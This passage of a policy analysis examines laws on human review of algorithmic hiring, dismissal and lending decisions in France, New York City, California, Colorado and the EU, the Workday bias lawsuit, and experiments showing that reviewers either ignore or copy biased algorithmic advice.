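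An authority has separate duties whenever it uses an algorithm to make an individual decision or to help an official make one, even if the algorithm processes no personal data. It must mention the algorithm in the decision and, on request, explain the main rules, the data and the weight of each factor in that person's case. These duties apply whether or not an official really made the decision, so they avoid the question that was argued in the Austrian courts for five years.

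*Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024), a report by France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, says that the institution has received few complaints about algorithms. People tend to contest the result rather than the process, which they cannot see. The report also cites court rulings and research that question how much officials contribute to decisions that authorities describe as only partly automated.

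In 2023 a French government bill on full employment reorganised how the state refers unemployed people to the bodies that support them, such as the national employment service, the départements and the local centres for young people. In *Amendement n° AS74*, four Socialist members of the National Assembly proposed that an information system could make this referral only if an official checked that it was justified (Delaporte, Aviragnet and colleagues, 2023). They argued that the choice was highly sensitive and required empathy and an understanding of emotions, which algorithms lack. Members of the Assembly rejected the amendment.

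The amendment would have filled a gap, because the general exception lets agencies automate such decisions. An official who looked at the referral might have noticed that the proposed centre was two hours from the person's home, or that she needed treatment before training. But the amendment required only that an official check each referral. It did not guarantee officials enough time to do this or protection from supervisors who disliked their conclusions, and Polish clerks had lacked both.

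## Hiring and dismissal rules in New York City and California

Neither Canada's directive nor the right to due process that Houston's teachers relied on binds private employers. American employers, unlike lenders, generally do not have to give reasons to the people they reject. Applicants who suspect that software rejected them have therefore turned to discrimination law. New York City and California have adopted rules that depend on how much a person took part in the decision.

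### A rejection at 1:50 in the morning

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs from 2017 onwards at companies that used Workday's recruitment software. He says he was turned down every time. Workday's platform collects applications on the employer's website and can compare each one with the vacancy. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out his allegations that Unum rejected him at 1:50 a.m. after he applied at 12:55 a.m., and that Hewlett Packard rejected him for a post that matched the contract work he was already doing there.

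Mobley sued Workday, not the employers. The federal discrimination statutes cover employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. The judge, Rita Lin, agreed that it was not an employment agency, because agencies find candidates and Workday only screens people who found the vacancy themselves. But the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent. If a company lets an outside firm reject applicants on its behalf, that firm can be liable as its agent, whether it uses clerks or software.

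This does not make every software company an agent. Lin gave the example of an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker is not responsible, because the employer chose the rule and the spreadsheet only applied it. According to Mobley, Workday's tools took part in the choice by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

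Lin also asked what would happen if a vendor sold a tool that secretly screened out graduates of historically Black colleges. An employer that didn't know about the screening would not have intended to discriminate. If nobody could sue the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

She dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool has a bad effect is not the same as intending it. His remaining claims do not require proof of intent. They allege disparate impact, which means that a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group.

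### Workday's answer that recruiters decide

Workday's defence is that people at its customer companies have the final say. It told Fortune (2025) that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that customers keep full control of the process. SCHUFA made a similar argument about banks.

Lin did not think this was enough to stop the case. In her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), she allowed Mobley's lawyers to notify other applicants over 40, who could then join the age claim. Workday had argued that its software could not reject anyone unless the employer took some action. Lin replied that the claim was about the software taking part in the decision, which is broader than rejecting people automatically. Workday's Candidate Skills Match feature labels applicants "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". An applicant labelled "low" could belong to the group even if a recruiter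 rejected them.

The recruiters' conduct may still matter at trial. If they ignored the labels, the labels can't have caused the rejections. But if they never opened a file marked "low", Workday's customers would have exercised little of the control that Workday describes.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the group, arguing that there was no evidence its AI had scored most of its members. Workday also compared 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature with nearly 500 that had not. The plaintiffs reported being rejected or hearing nothing from both sets of employers.

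That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because rejection is the usual outcome anywhere. Workday's customers received over 356 million applications in 2024 and made over 27 million offers, according to the plaintiffs' figures, which the radio station Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. A useful test would compare how often older and younger applicants got through, with and without the feature. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert has not analysed age because the data obtained so far does not include it.

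The same arithmetic makes Mobley's 100 rejections less striking. Even without discrimination, an applicant with a 2% chance each time would be rejected 100 times in a row in 13% of cases, compared with about one case in 2,700 for an applicant with an average chance. The rejection at 1:50 a.m. is better evidence that nobody read the application. But the employer might have set a simple "kill question" that Mobley answered wrongly, in which case the software would be more like Lin's spreadsheet.

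The case has nevertheless survived several attempts to narrow it. In March 2026 Lin held that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims over age (HR Dive, 2026). In June she let claims under California law go ahead, along with a claim that the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of disability (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The plaintiffs have since asked to represent much larger classes of applicants. Lin will hear that request and Workday's motion on 9 March 2027. Workday denies that its tools discriminate, and no court has yet found that they do.

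Private lawsuits like this one matter more now that the federal government has withdrawn from such cases. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley at an early stage. But in April 2025, President Trump ordered it to stop using disparate impact in enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

### New York City's test of how much the score counts

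Mobley needs years of litigation to find out what the software did with his applications. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, was meant to make employers disclose some of that information in advance. It covers software that screens job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using it.

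The law covers a tool only if it produces a score, classification or recommendation that the employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined this phrase narrowly. The employer must rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other single criterion, or use it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. The definition would apply as follows to a few hypothetical employers:

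| How the employer uses the score | Does the law cover the tool? |
|---|---|
| It rejects everyone below 60 and looks at nothing else | Yes |
| The score counts for 40%, the CV for 30% and the interview for 30% | Yes |
| The score, the CV and the interview count for a third each | No |
| A recruiter chooses someone, but a low score cancels the choice | Yes |
| A recruiter "considers" the score along with everything else | Probably not, if that is true |

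The last employer can easily conclude that it needs no audit and owes candidates no notice. It can have a recruiter look at the ranked list and then call the score one factor among several. The recruiter may really weigh all the factors, but a recruiter who never opens the low-ranked files has relied on the score alone for those applicants. An outsider can't tell which happened without seeing how the recruiter works, and the employer is the first to judge.

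For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13, under 5% in each case. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may use no such software, and others may have decided that their recruiters keep enough discretion to put it outside the definition. The paper calls this "null compliance" because a missing report looks the same whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law.

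The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement and published the findings in December 2025. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about such complaints, staff misdirected 75% of the calls.

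Two complaints in a city of more than eight million people is weak evidence that employers follow the law. Candidates learn about the software mainly from the notice, so they are less likely to complain when an employer wrongly omits it. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that the penalty can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but that is a serious deterrent only if the penalty is likely to be enforced.

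Full compliance with Local Law 144 would still not guarantee applicants a human decision. The audit compares selection rates between groups. If a tool passes 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 1,000 women, the women's rate is 0.6 times the men's. The employer must publish that ratio, but the law sets no minimum. A ratio that low could still support a claim under other discrimination law. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one. Local Law 144 also doesn't require anyone to check whether recruiters ever disagree with the score.

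The definition may even discourage employers from being candid. An employer that admits relying heavily on its software has to pay for an audit and publish possibly embarrassing numbers, while a competitor with the same software and a nominal reviewer does neither. A better rule would cover any tool that ranks or rejects applicants, whatever weight the employer says it gives the result. The rule would require audits of more software that does no harm, but the city would no longer have to establish how much a recruiter relied on the result.

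### Why California's first bill failed

California's legislators concentrated on existing workers. In 2025 they passed SB 7, Senator Jerry McNerney's "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline, dismiss or deactivate workers. An app-based company deactivates a driver by blocking the driver's account. According to Law360, the bill would also have made employers notify workers about automated systems used for discipline, dismissal, promotion and hiring.

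Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. He shared the concern about harm to workers, but objected that the notice requirements were unfocused and would apply even to businesses using harmless tools. He also wanted to see how well the state privacy agency's new rules worked before adding to them. Employers' groups, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, had opposed the bill on similar grounds.

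McNerney introduced a narrower bill, SB 947, in February 2026. The California Federation of Labor Unions proposed it, according to the California Legislature's Senate analysis, *SB 947* (2026). Employers seem to have objected mainly to its overlap with existing rules. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), written for employers, describes the bill as adding significant new duties on top of existing regulations.

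Legislators weakened the bill further as it moved through the two chambers, according to the versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). An early version let workers sue for damages, and a later one left enforcement to officials. Workers would have received a copy of the last 12 months of the data behind the decision, but under the final text they would get only a description. The drafters also changed "worker" to "employee" and removed deactivation from the main duties, which makes the law less useful to drivers and couriers.

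Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, together with several others on AI. His public comment, quoted in *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (Kobie, 2026), was about California leading where the White House had not, and did not explain why he found this version acceptable. Judging by the changes, he probably accepted it because SB 947 does not require general advance notice to staff, the part of SB 7 he had criticised most.

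SB 7 had applied to hiring and promotion mainly through those notices. Its ban on sole reliance, like the one in SB 947, covered only discipline and dismissal. Legislators had therefore already left hiring outside the requirement for a human final say when they gave up the notices to get the bill signed. They could also point to the privacy agency's rules, which cover hiring and promotion and which SB 947 expressly leaves in force.

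There are practical reasons to start with dismissal. Dismissed employees lose their income, and a company dismisses far fewer people than it rejects. Having a person corroborate 20 dismissals a year takes far less work than corroborating 950 rejections per vacancy. But workload does not explain why promotion is left out, since the numbers there are small too. Under SB 947, an employee whom software ranks too low for promotion gets no review, even though she would get one if the employer later relied on the same score to dismiss her.

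### Corroborating a dismissal

GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the statute, which employers must follow from 1 July 2027. The definition of an automated decision system resembles New York's but omits the word "substantially". A system counts if the employer uses its score or recommendation to assist or replace human discretion and it materially affects people. An employer therefore can't exempt software from the law by calling it "decision support".

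The employer's duties then depend on how much it relies on the system. It may never rely solely on the system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies "primarily" on the output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output for the decision if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or if the employer can't corroborate it. The reviewer can therefore do more than advise, since a manager who still wants to go ahead would need other grounds.

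Suppose a warehouse's software flags a packer for dismissal because she handled 62 items an hour, below a threshold of 70. In a meaningful review, the reviewer might open her personnel file and learn that she spent two weeks training new staff. The figure is correct but misleading, so the warehouse can't use it to dismiss her.

A less careful reviewer could look only at the scanner records, see that they show 62 items an hour, and confirm the dismissal. The statute seems to allow this, because it lets the reviewer use either the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as a supervisor's evaluation, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. Checking the original data catches a wrong calculation or a mistaken identity, but it won't reveal a good reason for a low figure. Requiring both would have made the duty much stronger. The statute also sets no minimum time for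 the review and requires no training.

An employer that relied primarily on the system must give the employee a separate written notice, in plain language, when it tells her the decision. The notice must disclose this reliance, state that a person reviewed and corroborated the result, name a contact for more information, and state that the employer may not retaliate. She can then ask for a meaningful description of her own data that the system used. But a dismissed employee gets the notice only after losing her job, and she has no right to a second review.

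The statute does not define "primarily", which creates a problem like the one in New York. An employer can avoid the corroboration and notice requirements by claiming that its managers gave more weight to their own impressions. California deals with this partly through the burden of proof. Once the authorities show that the employer used a system, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. A company with no record of what its manager considered would struggle to meet that burden.

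This provision is carelessly drafted, though. It shifts the burden for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", although the drafters had replaced "deactivation" with "termination" almost everywhere else. An employer might argue that the burden doesn't shift when it dismisses someone, but the next clause refers to a "termination decision", which suggests that legislators meant to include dismissals.

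Only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, so an employee depends on one of them taking up her case. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes an hour and costs the employer $60, skipping it saves money unless the chance of a penalty exceeds 12%. The authorities can also ask a court for an injunction, punitive damages and legal fees, which would make a large employer more cautious.

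A union and an employer can waive the statute through a collective agreement, provided the agreement does so clearly, sets out pay and working conditions, and protects employees from algorithmic management. A strong union could use this to obtain better protection than the statute provides, such as advance notice of new software or a joint committee to hear appeals. But the statute doesn't specify how much protection the agreement must contain, so a weak union might accept a vague promise in return for higher pay. A union gains the power to override a dismissal only if it bargains for it.

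### The privacy agency's rules on hiring, promotion and loans

The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules on automated decisions took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply to companies covered by the state's consumer privacy law, which excludes many small firms. They cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, health care and work, including hiring, promotion and dismissal.

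The rules apply when technology replaces human decision-making, or "substantially" replaces it, meaning that the business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must meet three conditions:

- The person must know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision.
- They must review and analyse the output together with any other information relevant to the decision.
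- They must have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The manager described earlier, who rejects red-marked applicants without opening their files, would fail the second condition even if she understands the colours and has full authority to interview anyone. Polish job-centre clerks would often have failed it too, since they had authority but little time.

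This standard is clearer than New York's because it depends on what the reviewer did, not on the weight an employer gives a score. It is also harder to satisfy with just a signature. Like SB 947, it sets no minimum review time and does not require the employer to measure how often reviewers catch mistakes. An investigator would have to reconstruct the reviewers' work from records, such as which files they opened and for how long.

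A business that fails the test may still use the technology. It must tell people beforehand, explain on request how the technology reached its result, and generally let them opt out. It can refuse an opt-out if it lets them appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the decision. An employer using the technology for promotions can therefore either let candidates opt out or offer them an appeal.

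Job applicants have less protection, because an employer can refuse to let them opt out, without offering an appeal, if it uses the technology only to assess their ability to do the job and the technology works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Workday describes its tools in much the same terms. Applicants who doubt that description would have to challenge it with very little evidence, much as Mobley has done.

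California's rules on lending also cover less than they appear to, because the state's privacy law exempts personal information already covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy statute. This includes much of what banks collect from people applying for personal loans. Many people refused loans in California will therefore have a right to reasons under federal law, but no right under these rules to have a person reconsider the decision.

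The privacy rules and SB 947 can lead to different results for the same dismissal. If the warehouse's reviewer understands the packing figures, reads the personnel file and can keep the packer on, the decision has enough human involvement to fall outside the privacy rules. SB 947 still applies if the employer relied primarily on the figures, so the packer gets a notice afterwards despite the careful review. In New York City, a careful review can mean that the employer doesn't have to inform the employee.

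### Colorado's postponed appeal

Colorado went further than either in 2024, when it passed an act on AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions, including those about jobs and loans. A person could appeal an adverse decision, and the company had to have a human review the appeal if technically feasible. The act made an exception where an appeal was not in the person's best interest, for instance because delay might endanger someone's life.

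Colorado's act would have given rejected applicants a human review even when the software worked well, unlike California's hiring exception. It would also have covered decisions in which a recruiter took part, if the software was a substantial factor. But technology companies disliked the act, as did Jared Polis, the governor who had signed it. Legislators first postponed its start from February to the end of June 2026.

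They then replaced it in May 2026, before the appeal took effect, with a lighter law due to start on 1 January 2027, so no company in Colorado has to offer the appeal until then. The new law appears to still let people correct wrong data and ask for a meaningful human review after an adverse decision, but only as far as this is commercially reasonable. A bank could probably afford to review a few hundred refused loans a month. An employer with 2,400 applicants for a post might say that it could not, although only those who ask would need a review. Regulators or courts will have to decide how much cost is reasonable.

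## The EU AI Act's oversight duty and an experiment with recruiters and bank staff

New York City's and California's rules mostly bind employers that use hiring software. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also binds the supplier, which must design the software so that a person can oversee and overrule it. But someone who can overrule a biased system might not do so. European Commission researchers tested this on 1,411 recruiters and bank staff in Italy and Germany.

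### What the Act requires

Most of the Act's duties concern systems it classes as high-risk. These include software for filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, deciding on promotion or dismissal, and assessing people's creditworthiness. A supplier can avoid the high-risk label if its tool performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if the tool profiles people, as candidate-scoring tools normally do. An employer that might avoid New York City's law by calling the score one factor among several therefore can't avoid the Act that way.

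Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, notice when it goes wrong, interpret its output, and stop it. That person must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in a particular case. The article explicitly mentions automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it.

Article 26 requires an employer or bank that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Before using such a system at work, an employer must also inform the affected workers and their representatives, which is a weaker duty than consulting them.

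The AI Act's oversight duty does not require a human to have the final say. A bank could let software refuse loans on its own while a trained employee watches the results and steps in when something looks wrong. Whether a person must take part in a particular decision depends on other laws, chiefly Article 22 of the GDPR. The Act also sets no minimum time per case and no number of errors that overseers must catch.

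The EU has postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, which gives employers and banks more time to prepare.

### A hiring and lending game

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, report an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. Professionals might not care whom they chose from a list of invented applicants, so the researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to serve as real ones.

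These applicants did two tasks. In the first, they had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could, and managed 61 on average. In the second, they decided how much they would repay of a loan of 100 points that grew to 300. They could choose any amount from 0 to 300, and chose 108 on average.

The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would do well at the sums and who would repay most. The discriminatory models used each applicant's age, education, income, gender, nationality and "interview score", which came from a few questions about motivation and confidence. The fair models left out gender and nationality. The researchers had first tried a subtler correction but could not get satisfactory results for both at once.

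In the summer of 2023, the recruiters and bank staff each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 decided without advice, 474 had advice from a fair system and 477 had advice from a discriminatory one. Recruiters earned 4 points for each sum their hire got right, minus a wage of 100 points, so an average applicant would bring in 144 points, or about €6. Bank staff earned whatever the borrower repaid.

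The researchers told the third group that its system took gender and nationality into account, that relying on it could lead to discrimination, and that they were free to ignore it. The screen also showed how the system had graded each characteristic, so a recruiter could see that a man got a plus for being male and a woman a minus for being female. On this point the participants were better informed than the Polish job-centre clerks, and they had no supervisor to fear.

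### Frequent disagreement, no better choices

The professionals followed even the strongest recommendations only 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair system no more often than the discriminatory one. The two groups had been told which kind of system they were using, but they gave similar answers when asked afterwards how fair it had been.

The AI advice had some effect on the overseers' decisions. An applicant with a better overall grade had a better chance even after the researchers allowed for differences in age, education and the other characteristics. The EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), a web page by the Commission team behind the study, states that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", which is only roughly right.

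The professionals would have earned more by following the advice:

| | No advice | Fair system | Discriminatory system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid by the borrowers whom bank staff chose | 109 | 107 | 110 |
| Points repaid by the borrowers whom the system recommended | – | 115 | 120 |
| Sums solved by the applicants whom recruiters chose | 59 | 60 | 60 |
| Sums solved by the applicants whom the system recommended | – | 61 | 65 |

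Without advice, the professionals did no better than random selection, and advice did not improve their results. Gaudeul and colleagues' conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), attributes this to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. However, the table probably overstates the systems' performance, because the researchers did not test them on a new set of applicants.

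These results make it harder to judge human review by how often people disagree with the software. Polish clerks changed so few profiles that they did not seem to be checking them. The professionals in this experiment disagreed with nearly half of even the strongest recommendations, but this did not improve the choices or remove the bias. A bank with such figures could still plausibly argue that it did not "draw strongly" on the score, which is the test in the SCHUFA ruling.

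### Who gained and who lost

When the professionals decided without advice, they chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time, according to the researchers' statistical model. German professionals chose an Italian over a similar German about 44% of the time, while Italian professionals treated the two nationalities almost equally.

With the fair system, the advantage for women disappeared. The discriminatory system, which favoured men and Germans, shifted choices further towards men. Male professionals who used it went from preferring women to preferring men, while female professionals were less affected. The system also reduced Italian applicants' chances, even when the person choosing was Italian.

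The fair system did not remove the Germans' preference for German applicants. It ignored nationality, but the screen still showed it, and the person making the final choice could act on it. An employer who tested only the software would therefore miss part of the discrimination.

The researchers also checked whether accurate advice might help a prejudiced employer discriminate. Suppose a woman's work would score 7 and a man's 6, but the employer will hire a woman only if she is at least 2 points better. An accurate system shows a gap of 1, so the man gets the job. Without the system, the employer might wrongly guess that her work would score 8 and his 5, and hire her.

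Gaudeul and colleagues found no sign of this. Professionals who said they preferred one gender or nationality tended to choose it, but this tendency was about as strong with advice as without. The result is only mildly reassuring, because the professionals made too little use of the advice to discriminate more precisely with it.

### What the professionals said

The researchers then interviewed 13 of the professionals, and seven of them, all Italian, also joined group workshops. Many said they would follow their employer's policy even if it favoured some groups. A German banker asked whose side the system should take, and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." An overseer with this attitude may catch errors that cost the bank money, but has little reason to object to discrimination that seems profitable.

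Ben Green proposes making institutions, rather than individual officials, responsible for oversight. Gaudeul and colleagues agree that individual oversight is not enough, but warn that an institution can also fail if its own habits are biased.

The interviewees were happy to let AI process data, but trusted it less with decisions, particularly important ones. One would probably have accepted its advice on a car loan but not on a mortgage. They believed they were better than the system at seeing how an applicant's circumstances fit together. They thought it only added up separate characteristics, but the models could also take combinations into account. The plus and minus signs on the screen had encouraged this mistake, so making the explanation quick to read may also have made it misleading.

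They also complained, reasonably, that they had no CV, no chance to meet the applicant and no way of knowing how the interview score had been decided. They never learned whether their choices had turned out well, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system. Some of their apparent algorithm aversion may have been ordinary caution about a grade they could not check.

### When people copied the bias

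An American experiment found that people followed biased advice much more closely. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the University of Washington and Indiana University recruited 575 people online to screen CVs for 16 jobs, from sales engineer to housekeeper. Participants did not need hiring experience. The results cover the 528 who provided usable data.

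In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white men and two were equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men. Their names and their membership of student or community groups indicated their race. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded the 15% of rounds in which someone chose him, so the results leave out the participants' most careless decisions.

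The first round had no AI advice. In the other three, simulated advice treated the groups equally, favoured one moderately, or recommended only candidates from one group. The researchers based the moderate bias on how real language models ranked CVs, and also reversed it to see whether people would follow a bias in the other direction. These were the results for high-status jobs:

| Advice | How often the advice favoured white candidates | How often people chose mostly white candidates |
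|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Equal treatment | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only white candidates recommended | 100% | 90% |
| Only non-white candidates recommended | 0% | 9% |

When the system was moderately biased, participants reproduced its preferences almost exactly. They resisted a little when the bias was extreme, perhaps because it was easier to notice. Results for low-status jobs were broadly similar.

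Even people who called the advice poor were influenced by it. When it recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, their chance of choosing mostly white candidates fell by about 45 percentage points. Participants' opinions of the advice therefore did not reliably show how much it influenced them. Similarly, the Joint Research Centre found that professionals who said they had relied on the system were no more likely to follow it than the others.

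The four main candidates were equally qualified, so participants could use the advice to break a tie without lowering the quality of the shortlist. The figures therefore do not show that people would choose a worse candidate on a machine's advice. The measure also magnifies small changes, because choosing three people from two pairs always gives one pair a majority, and replacing one person can reverse it. But real recruiters often face close calls, and if they let the same software settle them all, one group repeatedly loses out even though each shortlist looks reasonable on its own.

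### Why the two experiments differ

The American participants had little time, saw only a simple recommendation for or against each candidate, and were not told about the bias in advance. The European participants were professionals who knew whether their system discriminated and had thought about their own priorities before seeing any advice. Any of these differences might explain why the Americans followed the advice more closely. The experiments also measured different things, so the 55% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

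Earlier research suggests people follow advice selectively. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Selten and colleagues in which police officers tended to trust an AI recommendation when it matched their professional judgment. A reviewer who does this will miss the AI's errors when he would have made the same ones himself. In the American experiment, however, people without advice chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates, so the advice seems to have introduced a preference that most of them didn't have before.

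Both experiments can show whether advice changes decisions, because they compare what people choose with and without it. Company records rarely allow this comparison, since nobody knows whom the recruiter would have chosen without the software. The researchers also controlled the bias in the advice, whereas an employer may not know that its system is biased.

But neither experiment reproduces the conditions of a real workplace. An applicant in the European game lost a few euros at most, and the professionals did not have to work with the person they hired or explain a bad loan to a manager. In a real bank, fear of blame might make officers check more carefully, or it might make them follow the score to protect themselves. Over several months they could also learn where the software tends to go wrong, which the professionals could not do with only 12 pairs of strangers. In both experiments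 people saw every candidate they had to choose between, so the results don't cover the hundreds whom software may remove before a recruiter opens the first file.

### Training, explanations and other remedies

To test one form of training, Wilson and colleagues had half the participants take an implicit association test before screening the CVs. The test measures how quickly someone pairs racial groups with words about high or low status, and some employers use such tests in bias training. The selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job appeared to rise by about 13% when participants took the test first. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the result supports running another trial but doesn't yet justify employers relying on the test.

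The evidence on explanations is mixed. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), cited by Wilson and colleagues, found that explanations are more useful when the task is difficult. In the European experiment, the explanations showed that the discriminatory system marked women down, yet people followed it as often as the fair one. Explanations can therefore fail to protect applicants. They may still have helped a little, but the experiment could not test this because no group received advice without explanations.

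Neither experiment tested whether reviewers should record their own decision on a file before they see the score. The European participants stated general preferences first, but saw the applicants and the grades together. The Americans made their first choices without advice, but on a different set of CVs. An employer could test this cheaply by having half its recruiters rate each file before they see the score, then comparing the two groups' results.

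Gaudeul and colleagues would give overseers guidance on when to override, ask them to record their reasons, and have someone review those reasons for patterns. A bank might then notice if its officers kept overruling a fair system to refuse Italians. They also want overseers to be able to add information that the system lacks and to find out how their decisions turned out. Outcomes are easier to track for loans than for hiring, but either way the overseer learns little about the people who were turned away.

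Their most useful proposal is to test the decisions people make with the software, as well as testing the software beforehand. Suppose a system recommends 100 of 1,000 Italian applicants and 100 of 1,000 similar German ones, but loan officers then approve 80 of the Italians and 95 of the Germans. Only a test of the final decisions would detect this difference. The researchers did not test any of these measures, so how well they work is not yet known.

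Testing beforehand is still useful, especially for language models. *BiasLab* (2026) measured the leanings of such models on workplace questions and recommends evaluating them before an employer uses their advice. All the models it tested favoured using AI in hiring, so an employer should probably not ask one whether to buy AI for hiring.

In *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (2025), Wilson and Caliskan, two of the American researchers, call for more impact assessments, rules that also cover unintentional harm, and incentives to develop responsible systems. The AI Act requires some of these assessments. Before they start using high-risk systems, public bodies, and banks that use them to score borrowers, must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights and describe how human oversight will work. Most private employers don't have to make this assessment, even when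 they use software to choose whom to hire or promote.

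## What happened when managers and loan officers overrode algorithms

The recruiters and bank staff in the Commission's experiment chose between strangers in a game. Researchers have also studied real firms, where they could see how long new employees stayed or whether borrowers repaid their loans. Overriding the algorithm made results worse in some of these firms and better in others.

### How often an override has to be right

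When a decision is yes or no and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding helps only if more than half of the overridden recommendations were wrong. Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 recommendations and gets 80% of them right. A reviewer overrides 100, of which 40 were wrong and 60 were right. She corrects 40 errors but introduces 60, so accuracy falls from 80% to 78%.

Like the loan reviewer in the earlier example, she finds mistakes more often than she would by chance, but not often enough. The number of overrides also limits their benefit, as it did in Poland, where job-centre clerks changed fewer than one profile in a hundred.

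The rule changes when one mistake costs more than the other. The bank described earlier earns €500 on a repaid loan and loses €4,000 on a default. If an officer approves people the scorecard would refuse, the bank gains only if more than eight in nine of them repay. If she refuses people the scorecard would approve, the bank gains if more than one in nine of them would have defaulted. In general, for overrides to help, the share of overridden decisions that were wrong must exceed the cost of a new error divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of the error it replaces.

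A profit-seeking bank therefore has reason to give its officers more freedom to refuse loans than to approve them, which is not what campaigners for a human final say intend. The calculation changes if it includes the applicant's losses. Suppose a wrongful refusal also costs her €3,500 because she can't buy the car she needs for work. If we ignore the effect of a default on the borrower, both errors then cost €4,000 and the bar drops back to one half.

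### Managers who hired against a job test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) was for years the best-known field study on hiring. It covered 15 firms that had introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whom they preferred.

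After a firm introduced the test, new employees stayed about 25% longer. This mattered to the firms because half of their employees left within 99 days, and the first several weeks were paid training.

The researchers measured overriding by counting one exception for each green applicant passed over when a manager hired a yellow one from the same pool, and one for each green or yellow applicant passed over when a manager hired a red one. They divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible in that pool. For example, if four green, four yellow and two red applicants compete for three jobs, a manager who hires two greens and a yellow makes two exceptions, because she passes over the other two greens. Hiring both reds and a yellow would make 18, the maximum. Her exception rate is therefore 2 ÷ 18, or 11%. The average in the data was 22%.

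The more often managers overrode the algorithm, the sooner their hires left. The estimates imply that employees would stay about 15% longer at a firm whose managers rarely overrode it (the 10th percentile) than at one whose managers often did (the 90th).

To check whether those managers simply had weaker green applicants, the researchers compared people whom a manager had passed over one month and the firm hired later with the people hired ahead of them. Passed-over greens stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference too small to be sure of. Passed-over yellows and greens stayed 12% to 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Six of the firms also recorded output per hour, and the researchers found no sign that managers there were accepting shorter stays to get faster workers.

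The study's data did not include job offers. If every green applicant turned the job down, a manager who then hired a yellow would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. The pattern held in pools with at least as many greens as jobs, where this is less likely. The study also judged hires by length of stay, which the vendor advertised its test as improving, so the measure somewhat favours the test. And the firms did not assign discretion at random. The evidence that many of these managers overrode the test badly is still fairly strong, but it doesn't show that every manager did, or that managers would do so in more skilled work.

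### Lenders who could move a slider

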